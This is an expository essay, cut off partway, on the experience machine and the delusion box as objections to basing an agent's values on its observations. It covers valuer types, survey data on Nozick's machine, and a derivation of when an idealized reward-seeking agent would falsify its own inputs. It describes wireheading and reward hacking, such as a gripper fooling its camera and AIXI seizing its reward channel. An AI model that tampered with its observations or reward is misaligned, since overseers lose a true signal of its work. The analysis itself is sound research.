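# The experience machine and the delusion box as objections to grounding values in observations

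## Three ways values can depend on observations

The experience machine and the delusion box are thought experiments about agents that could live inside a perfect illusion. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the experience machine, which gives its users any experiences they choose, even though the events they seem to experience aren't happening. In 2011, the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Both devices count against the proposal that what an agent wants can be a matter of what it observes or expects to observe. The objection is that such an agent would have no reason to refuse the illusion.

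One reason to ground values in observations is that seeing and hearing go on much as before when an agent changes its mind about what the world is made of. People change their minds in this way, and an artificial agent that learns will too. Wants that refer to things in the old picture can then no longer refer to anything. Whether the experience machine and the delusion box refute the proposal depends on what it means for a value to depend on observations, which could mean at least three things.

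### World models and utility functions

Suppose a gardener looks after a greenhouse in winter without going inside. A gauge on the kitchen wall reads "good" or "bad", and the gardener uses its readings to infer whether the heater is running and the tomatoes are alive. The heater and the tomatoes belong to the *hidden state*, the part of the world that the gardener cannot inspect directly. Each reading is an *observation*, which is whatever reaches an agent through its senses or sensors at one step. To infer the hidden state from observations, the gardener needs a *world model*, a representation of how the hidden state changes and produces observations.

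*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) defines these terms in the usual mathematical way. At step *t* the world is in a hidden state *z*<sub>t</sub>. The agent receives an observation *x*<sub>t</sub> that depends on this state, perhaps with some noise, and chooses an action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. A world model consists of the probability of each observation in each state and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. The model can be wrong. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map labels a highway as the customer's address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic.

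Several hidden states can produce the same observation, so an agent usually needs more than its latest observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a row of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability, and a step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. If the agent steps east and does not observe the goal, the probabilities that it is in the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another such step they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. This distribution over hidden states is the agent's *belief*. It becomes uneven because the same action has different effects in the three cells.

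A *utility function* is a rule that assigns each outcome a number measuring how much an agent wants it. For Levine, an outcome is a whole trajectory, including hidden states, and the agent picks the way of acting with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by the probabilities in its world model. A classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions under which one number per outcome is enough. If an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability never reverse them abruptly, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their order, then the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. Only the zero point and the unit of that function are arbitrary.

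The gardener might assign 1 to a winter in which the tomatoes live and 0 to one in which they die. The definition doesn't require the gardener to ever find out which winter occurred.

### Why observations look like a safe anchor

The utility function assigns these numbers to outcomes as the world model describes them, which causes a problem when the agent replaces the model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that uses classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, whose basic terms may not include atoms. Its utility function assigns no number to the new states, so the agent cannot plan until something supplies one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology here is the states and things in a model)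 and proposes to resolve it by matching the new model's states to the old model's.

Leaving the utility function unchanged can be worse than having none. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are fundamental. Given the evidence for nuclear and quantum physics, a sensible agent with this goal would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. But this agent can't conclude that, and the simplest hypothesis it can consider is that a gigantic computer, built of fundamental atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

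Observations avoid these problems because, as de Blanc notes, the set of possible percept sequences (a percept is an observation) stays the same when the model changes. The gauge in the kitchen has two readings whether the gardener thinks of the greenhouse in terms of warmth and plants or in terms of molecules, and a utility function that counts "good" readings works under either description. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent with unlimited computing power, relies on this. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, and it maximizes reward, which is one of those inputs. The hypotheses are programs that all make their predictions about the webcam in the same format, but they may have nothing in common internally, and Arbital points out that no general rule exists for reading the quantity of diamond out of them.

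The approach also does not require a special reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough initial segment of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. This allows a very wide class of goals, but the utility functions still do not take hidden states as input.

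Verificationism also gives a philosophical reason to take observations seriously. Its proponents, chiefly the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century, held that the content of a claim is the experience that would verify it. Schrenk, in *Meaning (verification theory)*, quotes Moritz Schlick's version: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." On this view, wanting the greenhouse to be in good condition seems to be the same as wanting the experiences that would verify that it is.

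Few philosophers now accept the theory in that form. Even Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, treated the formula as a first approximation, since it excluded some scientific sentences as well as the metaphysical ones it was meant to exclude. But one of Schrenk's examples shows how, on this theory, the experience that makes up a claim's content includes experience that nobody has. A verificationist would analyse "this fluid has a temperature of 100°C" as the conditional that if someone puts a mercury thermometer into the fluid, the mercury will go to the mark for 100. That conditional can be true of a fluid that no thermometer ever touches.

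De Blanc rejects grounding an agent's values in its observations. He argues that an agent's builders care about the changes it makes to its environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by a system the agent may try to manipulate. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives an example. Someone wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate, and presses a reward button when they see one there. A capable enough agent could get the same reward by making a fake apricot, taking over the button, altering the link between the button and the agent's input, or taking control of the input channel.

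This argument looks decisive against wanting the reward signal itself, but it is less clear that it works against every way of tying values to observations. A fake apricot that fools an observer across the room would not fool anyone who cut it open, and a value could depend on what they would see inside, even if nobody ever cuts it open.

### Observation, predictive and world-state valuers

An *observation valuer* is an agent whose utility depends only on the observations it actually receives. Its utility function has the form *u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub>), so two trajectories with the same observations have the same utility, even if their hidden states differ. AIXI is an observation valuer because its reward is part of its input. Levine describes another case from theoretical neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution *g* over observations. If a creature's *g*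 assigns high probability to normal body heat, a chill is an improbable observation, and the creature acts to get warm. The full theory also includes a term for the value of information. Without that term, the creature maximizes the expected sum of log *g*(*x*<sub>t</sub>), which is a utility function of observations alone.

A *predictive valuer* is an agent whose utility for a state depends only on what it would be likely to observe from that state under each possible sequence of actions, including actions it never takes. A *test* is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow them. In state *s*, a test has probability P(*x*<sub>1</sub>…*x*<sub>n</sub> | *s*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>n</sub>). Two states are *predictively equivalent* if every test has the same probability in both, and a predictive valuer must assign such states the same utility. If any test has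 a different probability in the two states, the valuer may assign them different utilities, even if it never runs that test.

The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops a formal version of this, with rewards that attach to states defined by their observable consequences. Such rewards are defined using only actions and observations, so they have a value in every ontology, which was the appeal of grounding values in observations. The essay's main example is a paperclip-making agent with a closed box of scrap metal. The agent works the machinery inside with levers on the outside, and the sounds give only hints about the result. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery thrash about, which ruins the metal's shape. To have paperclips, the agent must therefore keep the shutter closed, and the paperclips out of sight, most of the time. A predictive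 valuer can want paperclips behind a closed shutter because of what it would see if it looked, whereas an observation valuer that counts paperclips seen has no use for them there.

A *world-state valuer* is an agent whose utility may differ between states that predict the same observations. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to specify human values, comes close to saying that people are world-state valuers. People care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out. These cases are evidence that people are not observation valuers. I don't think they settle whether people are world-state valuers or predictive valuers, since a long enough search might find the missing person, and a predictive valuer could care about what that search would find.

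Agents that value world states also bring back the original difficulty. *The Pointers Problem* observes that someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and that it is unclear what would satisfy that value if there are no ghosts. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* adds a problem about learning. If two states differ in reward but not in anything observable, the agent cannot find out by experiment which one it is in, even if the best action depends on it.

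All three agents can have the same world model and the same evidence. None of them sees the hidden state, and each acts on its belief about it. They differ only in what their utility depends on. The observation valuer's utility depends on the observations it receives, while the predictive valuer's also depends on the observations it would have received if it had acted differently.

### The greenhouse

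A small example allows an exact comparison of the three. The greenhouse is in bad condition, and the agent's only sensor, the gauge, reads "bad". The agent can take one action. It can try to repair the greenhouse, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing, or it can fit the gauge with either a removable box or a sealed one. Either box makes the gauge read "good" whatever the condition of the greenhouse.

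The boxes are simple delusion boxes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) represents Ring and Orseau's device as a function *d* that turns the observation the environment sends into the one the agent receives. In these boxes, *d* turns both "good" and "bad" into "good".

After its choice the agent can only wait or try to remove a box, at every step from then on. Waiting changes nothing. The agent's world model is correct, and it contains four states that the choice can lead to:

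| State | Greenhouse | Box | Gauge reads | Result of trying to remove a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | bad | none | "bad" | stays in B |
| G | good for ever | none | "good" | stays in G |
| D | bad | removable | "good" | moves to B |
| L | bad | sealed | "good" | stays in L |

Repair leads to G with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, while each box always leads to its own state. D is a *removable illusion*, meaning that some available action would expose its observations as false. L is a *sealed illusion*, meaning that no available action would do so. Which of these four states can each kind of valuer tell apart?

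## The experience machine argument and its evidence

A world-state valuer can tell all four greenhouse states apart. A predictive valuer can tell D from G, because trying to remove the box brings back the "bad" reading in D and changes nothing in G. But it must give L and G the same utility, because every test has the same probability in both. An observation valuer that wants "good" readings gets them in G, D and L for as long as it waits. It would rather fit a box than attempt the repair, because a box guarantees those readings and the repair gives them with probability 0.9.

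Nozick's experience machine involves a similar bargain. Someone who wanted only certain experiences would have good reason to accept, but Nozick thought that most people would refuse. For decades philosophers took the refusal as evidence that people care about more than their experiences. Since 2010 several researchers have surveyed people about the offer, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

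### Nozick's two versions

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that the person feels they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank picking the next two years' worth. While inside, they think it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after other people, and Nozick asks readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines. The brief distress of deciding is no reason to refuse either, since a lifetime of bliss follows.

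Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things as well as experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks that someone who has been in the tank for a long time is not any sort of person, whether brave, cowardly, kind or unkind. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, a human-made machine limits its users to what people can construct and cuts them off from any deeper reality.

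He then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn its users into the sort of people they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result they would have produced themselves. Nozick thinks that something would still be missing, and suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality. The result machine is a useful test because it changes the world as well as the user's experiences. A machine that kept tomatoes alive would satisfy a gardener who wanted only living tomatoes, but not one who wanted to keep them alive herself.

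Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). The choice is now whether to program the rest of one's life. Users forget having entered the machine, so knowing where their pleasures come from cannot spoil those pleasures, and a random device can add uncertainty. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick asks whether plugging in would give someone the very best life, or one that ties for best. He sets aside whether readers could know that they aren't already plugged in, whether the machine's experiences would make up a real world of their own, and how plugging in compares with a life of torture.

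The later version includes an example without a machine. Few parents would wish for their grown child a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the child never detected, such as friends who only pretend to admire the child's art, a partner with secret lovers, or a family whose own children detest their parent. Nozick writes that the deceived person enjoys the apparent admiration and love because they seem real, and wants them to be real.

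Neither version specifies whether anything the user did inside could expose the illusion. Nozick remarked in 1989 that someone on the machine would seem not to make any choices. If he is right, the user cannot expose the illusion, because they have no actions available. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) describes a machine that improves the options users appear to have but lets them choose. Whether those users could expose the illusion depends on what their options include.

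### The theories that the machine is meant to refute

*Mental state theories* of well-being hold that only how a life feels from the inside matters, in itself, to how good the life is for the person living it. The best known is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain matter in this way. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives another example, the view that people do well when they believe they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. Supporters of these theories can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better, but they hold that it does so only through the pleasure or other state of mind it causes.

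According to Bramble, hedonism appeals to people partly because it seems that nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting their experiences. But this thought supports at most a weaker claim, that two lives can differ in value only if they differ in experience. Someone could accept that claim without thinking that feelings are the only good things. For example, suppose that exercising the imagination is what makes a life good, and that any two people with the same experiences exercise it equally. Then lives with the same experiences always have the same value, but the value lies in the exercise and not in how it feels.

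Every mental state theory entails the weaker claim, so a pair of lives alike in experience but unlike in value would refute both. An ordinary refusal to plug in is weaker evidence, because the life on offer and the life outside differ in experience. The person might simply prefer the experiences they would have outside, perhaps because they are familiar. Nozick could reply that the machine also supplies familiar experiences if the user asks for them. But most researchers who have tested the idea offered people a more enjoyable life rather than the same one.

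The weaker claim resembles the definition of an observation valuer, with experience in place of observations and well-being in place of utility. An observation valuer need not seek pleasure, since it could want dull or frightening observations. Experience differs from observations because it includes moods and thoughts as well as what arrives through the senses, so a drug could change someone's experience without changing their observations. Well-being also differs from utility, because well-being is what is good for a person, whereas an agent's utility can depend on things that do the agent no good. A hedonist about well-being can consistently want a stranger to be happy and give up some pleasure for it.

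### How a refusal could count against hedonism

Bramble reconstructs Nozick's argument with two premises. Plugging into the experience machine would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be, so hedonism is false. On this reading, Nozick asks whether you would plug in, but only to prompt an intuition about what is best for someone. The argument is therefore unaffected if a fear of electrodes would also keep people out. Readers can ask themselves directly whether plugging into a machine that works perfectly would be best for a friend or a stranger, and Bramble thinks most will still answer no.

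Some hedonists dispute the second premise. Fred Feldman has proposed a hedonism on which a pleasure adds more to a life when the person is pleased about something true, so enjoying a real success is worth more than enjoying an imagined one. This version is consistent with the claim that life in the machine is not best. But it is not a mental state theory, because two lives that feel exactly the same can differ in value.

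Other philosophers argue from what people say they would choose. The premises of one deductive version are that the vast majority of reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, and that if they do, reality is good for people in itself. Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to inferring what has value from what people value. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't value it is making a mistake.

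A more careful form of the argument uses inference to the best explanation, the principle that it is rational to believe the hypothesis that best explains what one has observed. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set it out in *Freebie Problem*. They argue that a life in the machine would offer much better inner experience than a life in reality, yet the vast majority of reasonable people still report that they prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. On their account, the best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to these people in itself, and the best explanation of why it matters to them is that it is good for them in itself. So a theory on which only inner experience is good for people must be false.

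Whether people are observation valuers depends on what explains their preference about the machine. The argument needs a second inference to conclude that reality is good for them.

Nozick denied that he was simply arguing from desire. He wrote in 1989 that a connection to actuality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that this is why people desire it. He rejected the view that the machine is defective only because people desire this connection and don't get it, since that would make "getting whatever you desire" the standard of a good life. By that standard, the machine would be good for the minority who would gladly plug in, but Nozick's view is that they would still be missing something.

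Some read the 1974 text differently. Bramble reports Feldman's point that Nozick wrote there of what "matters to us" and never mentioned welfare or intrinsic value, which suggests that he was making a claim about psychology. Even this narrower claim bears on whether people are observation valuers.

### What people say they would do

Most philosophers say they would not enter the experience machine. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether they would enter it. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 who answered this question said no or leaned that way, and 13% said yes or leaned that way.

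People respond differently when they imagine that they are already inside the machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students that their lives so far had been the work of an experience machine. The vignette, part of which appears in *a response to experience machine* (2022), includes an apology because someone else was supposed to be connected. The students could go back to real life, or stay and have the memory of the conversation removed. De Brigard gave each version of the vignette to 24 students. In one version, real life meant a maximum security prison, and 3 of the 24 (13%) chose to leave the machine. In another, real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and only half chose to leave. When De Brigard stressed that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay.

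De Brigard explained these answers by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. This bias also appears in choices that don't involve contact with reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students who filled in a survey were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. They could swap it for the other for free, but only about 10% did, although roughly half should have received the one they liked less. De Brigard concluded that if the same bias keeps people out of Nozick's machine and keeps his own students in theirs, people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

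This conclusion goes further than the data. The 13% figure comes from a choice between a familiar life and life in prison, and someone who cared a great deal about reality might still avoid prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the figure without mentioning the prison. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's text to a comparable group. Basil Smith, a philosopher who ran his own surveys, objected to the small samples and to a mismatch between the two stories. De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine, and not wanting to lose one's friends is different from an irrational attachment to the way things are.

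FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Cova and colleagues replicated the study's main finding in 2018. The replication supports the pattern of answers but doesn't show which explanation of it is right.

Three later studies varied the offer. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave four first-year classes in marketing and philosophy survey sheets that each contained one of seven scenarios. Seventy-nine students answered Nozick's 1974 version. Another scenario concerned a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose the machine or reality for good. Because he has spent equal time in each,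 neither choice is the status quo.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared a short version of the machine with less disruptive offers, including an "experience pill". Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, recruited adults in the United States online and offered them a permanent place in a single-user machine in 2062, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people. The basic offer was read by 140 participants. Another 101 read that their family and friends had all accepted machines of their own and would have no further contact with the participant.

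The table gives the share who chose the machine or the pill. Hindriks and Douven's figures are those in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Study | Offer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's 1974 text | 16% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Machine for a stranger already half in it | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine, short version | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | 53% |
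| Weijers, 2018 | Machine for one person | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 68% |

Three of these offers closely resemble Nozick's, and acceptance ranges from 16% to 42%. The samples and wording both differ, so it is hard to say what causes the spread. Weijers regards the 2062 scenario as a cleaner version of the original. For example, it specifies that users still seem to make decisions and sometimes face grief and hardship, and participants are told to ignore the effects on other people and assume that the machine works.

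The comparison is easier within the 2013 study, because all the scenarios went to the same classes. Responses to Nozick's text and to the story of Boris differ by about 40 percentage points. Weijers later attributed 16 of these points to removing irrelevant features from the offer, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality. The last change, which directly balances the status quo, therefore accounts for less than a third of the difference, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken status quo bias.

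According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the people who refused Nozick's original offer in the 2013 study gave reasons that conflict with the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Another 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a fair reply to the 1974 version but not to the 1989 one.

Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople and found the philosophers only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople rejected some part of the story or added something to it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

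The experience pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, as Buscicchi notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Acceptance rose by 24 points, as one would expect if some people refuse the machine because its observations are false. But 47% refused the pill too, so much of the resistance to the machine may have nothing to do with false observations. Kelly Inglis's survey at a Chinese university also supports this interpretation. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant bliss but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that people should try to achieve.

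The effect of family and friends is harder to interpret. People who want the company of their actual family, not of convincing copies, lose a reason to stay out of the machine once their family has gone. So do people who want only the experience of company, since the machine will provide it and reality no longer will. The rise from 42% to 68% is consistent with either motive. The 32% who still refused are more informative, because they turned down happier experiences and the apparent company of everyone they knew. Some may have distrusted the machine, but others presumably wanted something that no experience would give them.

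De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still explains people's reluctance to plug in through psychological factors, including risk aversion and status quo bias. The chapter also discusses virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. These are a weak parallel to Nozick's machine, since users know the environment is virtual and share it with other real people.

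### When pleasure is equal

The story of Boris is limited as a test of hedonism because the machine life is far more enjoyable than the real one, so people could choose it while thinking that reality is good as well. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. Suppose that contact with reality adds 10 units to the value of a life, that the machine life contains 60 units of pleasure and that the real life contains 30. The machine life is then worth 60 units and the real life 40. If both lives contained 30 units of pleasure, the real life would be worth more, by 40 to 30. Rowland points out that De Brigard's results fit this pattern, since 87% stayed in the machine to avoid prison and only 50% stayed when the alternative was wealth in Monaco.

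Rowland rewrote the story to remove the difference in pleasure and gave it to 81 people recruited online. In the new version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and half in reality, and his future will be equally long and happy whichever he chooses. Of the participants, 73 (90%) said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

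The participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buscicchi considers this mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that the participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. People with no preference would be expected to choose each option about equally often. On that assumption, even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, only about eight of those who chose reality were too, which leaves around 65 of the 81 participants with a real preference for reality. The missing option probably inflated the majority for reality, but most participants probably did prefer it.

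Boris's two futures could be equally happy and still feel quite different, so Rowland's question tests hedonism more directly than it tests the claim that lives can differ in value only if they differ in experience. Philosophers have designed other cases to test that claim. Shelly Kagan describes two successful businessmen who die believing that they had loving families and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner was stealing from the business. Both men had the same experiences. Roger Crisp compares someone who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries with someone who has the same experiences in a machine.

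Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, uses such pairs to argue against hedonism. The argument is that the person in contact with reality has higher welfare, hedonism entails that they don't, and so hedonism is false. Nobody in the comparison moves from one life to the other, so Lin thinks that status quo bias cannot affect the answer. The argument also doesn't depend on what anyone would choose or desire. Lin concludes that the experience machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

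Weijers and Nicholls object that contact with reality is a "freebie" in these comparisons. Nobody should be completely certain of a theory of well-being. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to reality being good in itself, and *v* the amount it would then add to a life. The real life has an expected advantage of *p* × *v*, which is positive whenever *p* is above zero. Even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should therefore choose the real life. If the machine offered extra pleasure worth *d*, they should choose reality only when *p* × *v* is greater than *d*. With *p* at 0.05 and *v* at 20 units, they should choose the machine if it offered more than one extra unit of pleasure.

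They make the point with a theory that hedonists reject, that well-being consists only in getting what you desire. If two lives contain equal well-being but only one is happy throughout, even a firm supporter of the theory should pick the happy one. Weijers and Nicholls would rather have people rate two lives from 1 to 10, one in a machine with very positive experiences and one in reality with slightly positive ones. This makes people weigh pleasure against reality and lets them rate both lives equally.

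Lin has a partial answer to the objection, since his argument is about which life is better, not which one to choose. A confident hedonist can think the two lives are probably equal in value and still choose the real one as a precaution. But Rowland asked what it would be best for Boris to do, and a cautious hedonist could sincerely answer that Boris should choose reality.

The freebie objection matters less if the question is whether people are observation valuers. Someone who picks the real life over one with the same observations, even as a precaution, must be basing the choice on something other than observations. Cases with identical experiences can show that a person cares about something else, though perhaps very little. To find out how much, one has to offer the person something for giving it up, as Nozick did.

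Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that people prefer the real life in such pairs because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person who lives it. Researchers on well-being treat the answer "I have responsibilities to others" as a failure to follow the instructions. Both are fair points about well-being. But a philosopher who stays out of the machine for the sake of a husband and son cares about people whose distress the machine would hide. That is good evidence that the philosopher is not an observation valuer, whatever it implies about hedonism.

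Together, these answers make it unlikely that most people are observation valuers. The evidence is weaker than the traditional argument suggested, because it consists of judgments about imaginary cases, which many people misread. Some respondents who chose to plug in may care only about their experiences. But almost all of Rowland's participants preferred reality when they had to give up nothing for it, and a sizeable minority of respondents preferred it in every survey where choosing it meant giving up pleasure.

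The same answers don't show whether people are predictive valuers or world-state valuers. Kagan's second businessman could have hired a detective or read the company's accounts, so his family's deception was an illusion he could have removed, though he never did. A predictive valuer could prefer the honest life because of what the detective would have found.

### Why the preference doesn't prove that reality is good

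Hedonists can accept that people want contact with reality and explain this desire without giving reality any value of its own. In Bramble's summary, Matthew Silverstein argues that judgments about well-being tend to follow desires, and that desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness. Keeping track of the real world usually leads to happiness, so people come to want it for its own sake. Crisp suggests an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake may have hunted better and received more food and esteem from the group. If either account is correct, people would prefer reality even if it added nothing to their lives.

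Bramble finds gaps in both accounts. Wanting contact with reality for oneself doesn't explain the judgment that such contact is good for people in general. Silverstein and Crisp also need to identify some intuitions about well-being that their explanations don't cover, or they will have none left to build a theory on. Bramble says he shares the intuition against the machine but doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

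Lin adds that explaining where people's values come from doesn't show that pleasure is the only good. If people have their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that reproduction is the only thing worth valuing. Similarly, a desire for reality that grew out of the pursuit of happiness might still be a desire for something good.

The dispute over the origins of the preference for reality doesn't affect the question about observation valuers, because a utility function describes what an agent wants, not how it came to want it. If a person would give up pleasure for contact with reality, their utility function depends on more than observations, whether they have this preference because such contact is really good or only because the preference once made people better hunters.

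## The delusion box and agents that value their inputs

Surveys can only suggest whether people are observation valuers, but an engineer could build an agent that is one. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau worked out what four idealized agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. Three would keep feeding themselves false observations, and the fourth avoids this only because it values nothing except information.

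AI researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats it as a special case of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how designers have defined a reward. The paper's example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. A wireheading agent interferes with the measurement itself, for instance by taking over the camera. Designers can fix the first problem with a better reward, but to fix the second they must keep the agent away from its reward signal. An observation valuer has no reason to care about this difference, because both methods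 can produce the same picture.

The idea is older than the delusion box. *Delusion Box*, a reference entry, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

### The agent and the box

Like AIXI, each of Ring and Orseau's agents considers every program that could be its environment and gives each a prior probability. It keeps a *history* of its actions and observations and discards any program that would have produced different observations in response to those actions. The remaining programs give a probability ρ(*x* | *h*, *a*) for each observation *x* that might follow history *h* and action *a*.

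The utility function *u* assigns a number to each history, and a second function *w* sets how much each future step counts. The value of an action is

*V*(*h*, *a*) = Σ<sub>x</sub> ρ(*x* | *h*, *a*) × [*w* · *u*(*hax*) + max<sub>a′</sub> *V*(*hax*, *a′*)]

where *hax* is the history after the agent has taken action *a* and received observation *x*. For each observation that might come next, the agent adds the utility of the resulting history to the value of the best action it could take afterwards. It then averages over the possible observations and picks the action with the highest average. Because the agent is as idealized as AIXI, nobody can blame its behaviour on poor planning.

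The delusion box sits between this agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program *d* that it writes for the box to run on each observation and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot respond to changes the agent makes to the agent's own inputs.

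The agent doesn't know from the start that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists. They intend the box to stand for any way a capable agent might control what reaches its sensors, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

The agent chooses a new program for the delusion box at every step, so it could let the true observations through again at any time. If it never does, that is because its utility function gives it no reason to.

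Ring and Orseau give "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, although they include proofs where they can. Some of their arguments are short derivations, and others cover only special cases.

### The reward-seeking agent

Each of the reward-seeking agent's observations consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the world. The agent's utility at each step is the reward, and it weights the next *m* steps equally. With a delusion box, it can replace every reward with the maximum, 1.

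It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward it would get without using the box. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so the value of trying is at least *P*. If the agent makes no attempt to use the box, it gets *r* when the box exists. When there is no box, Ring and Orseau allow it the full reward of 1. The value of not trying is then at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), or 1 − *P*(1 − *r*). Trying is certain to be better when

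*P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

This threshold is cautious because it is based on the assumption that a world without a box would be as rewarding as possible. If honest work instead earns *r* whether or not there is a box, and trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing, the agent should try to use the box whenever *P* is greater than *r*.

| Average reward without the box, *r* | Ring and Orseau's threshold, 1/(2 − *r*) | Threshold if honest work always earns *r* |
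|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The last row applies to the greenhouse, where an agent that values its observations would choose a box over a repair if it were more than 90% sure the box would work.

An agent that earns more reward without the box needs more confidence that the box will work before it uses it, but the required confidence stays below 1 unless the agent already earns the maximum reward. Exploration would probably raise the agent's confidence above this threshold. By running a program on the box for a single step, the agent learns whether the program works and loses at most one step's reward.

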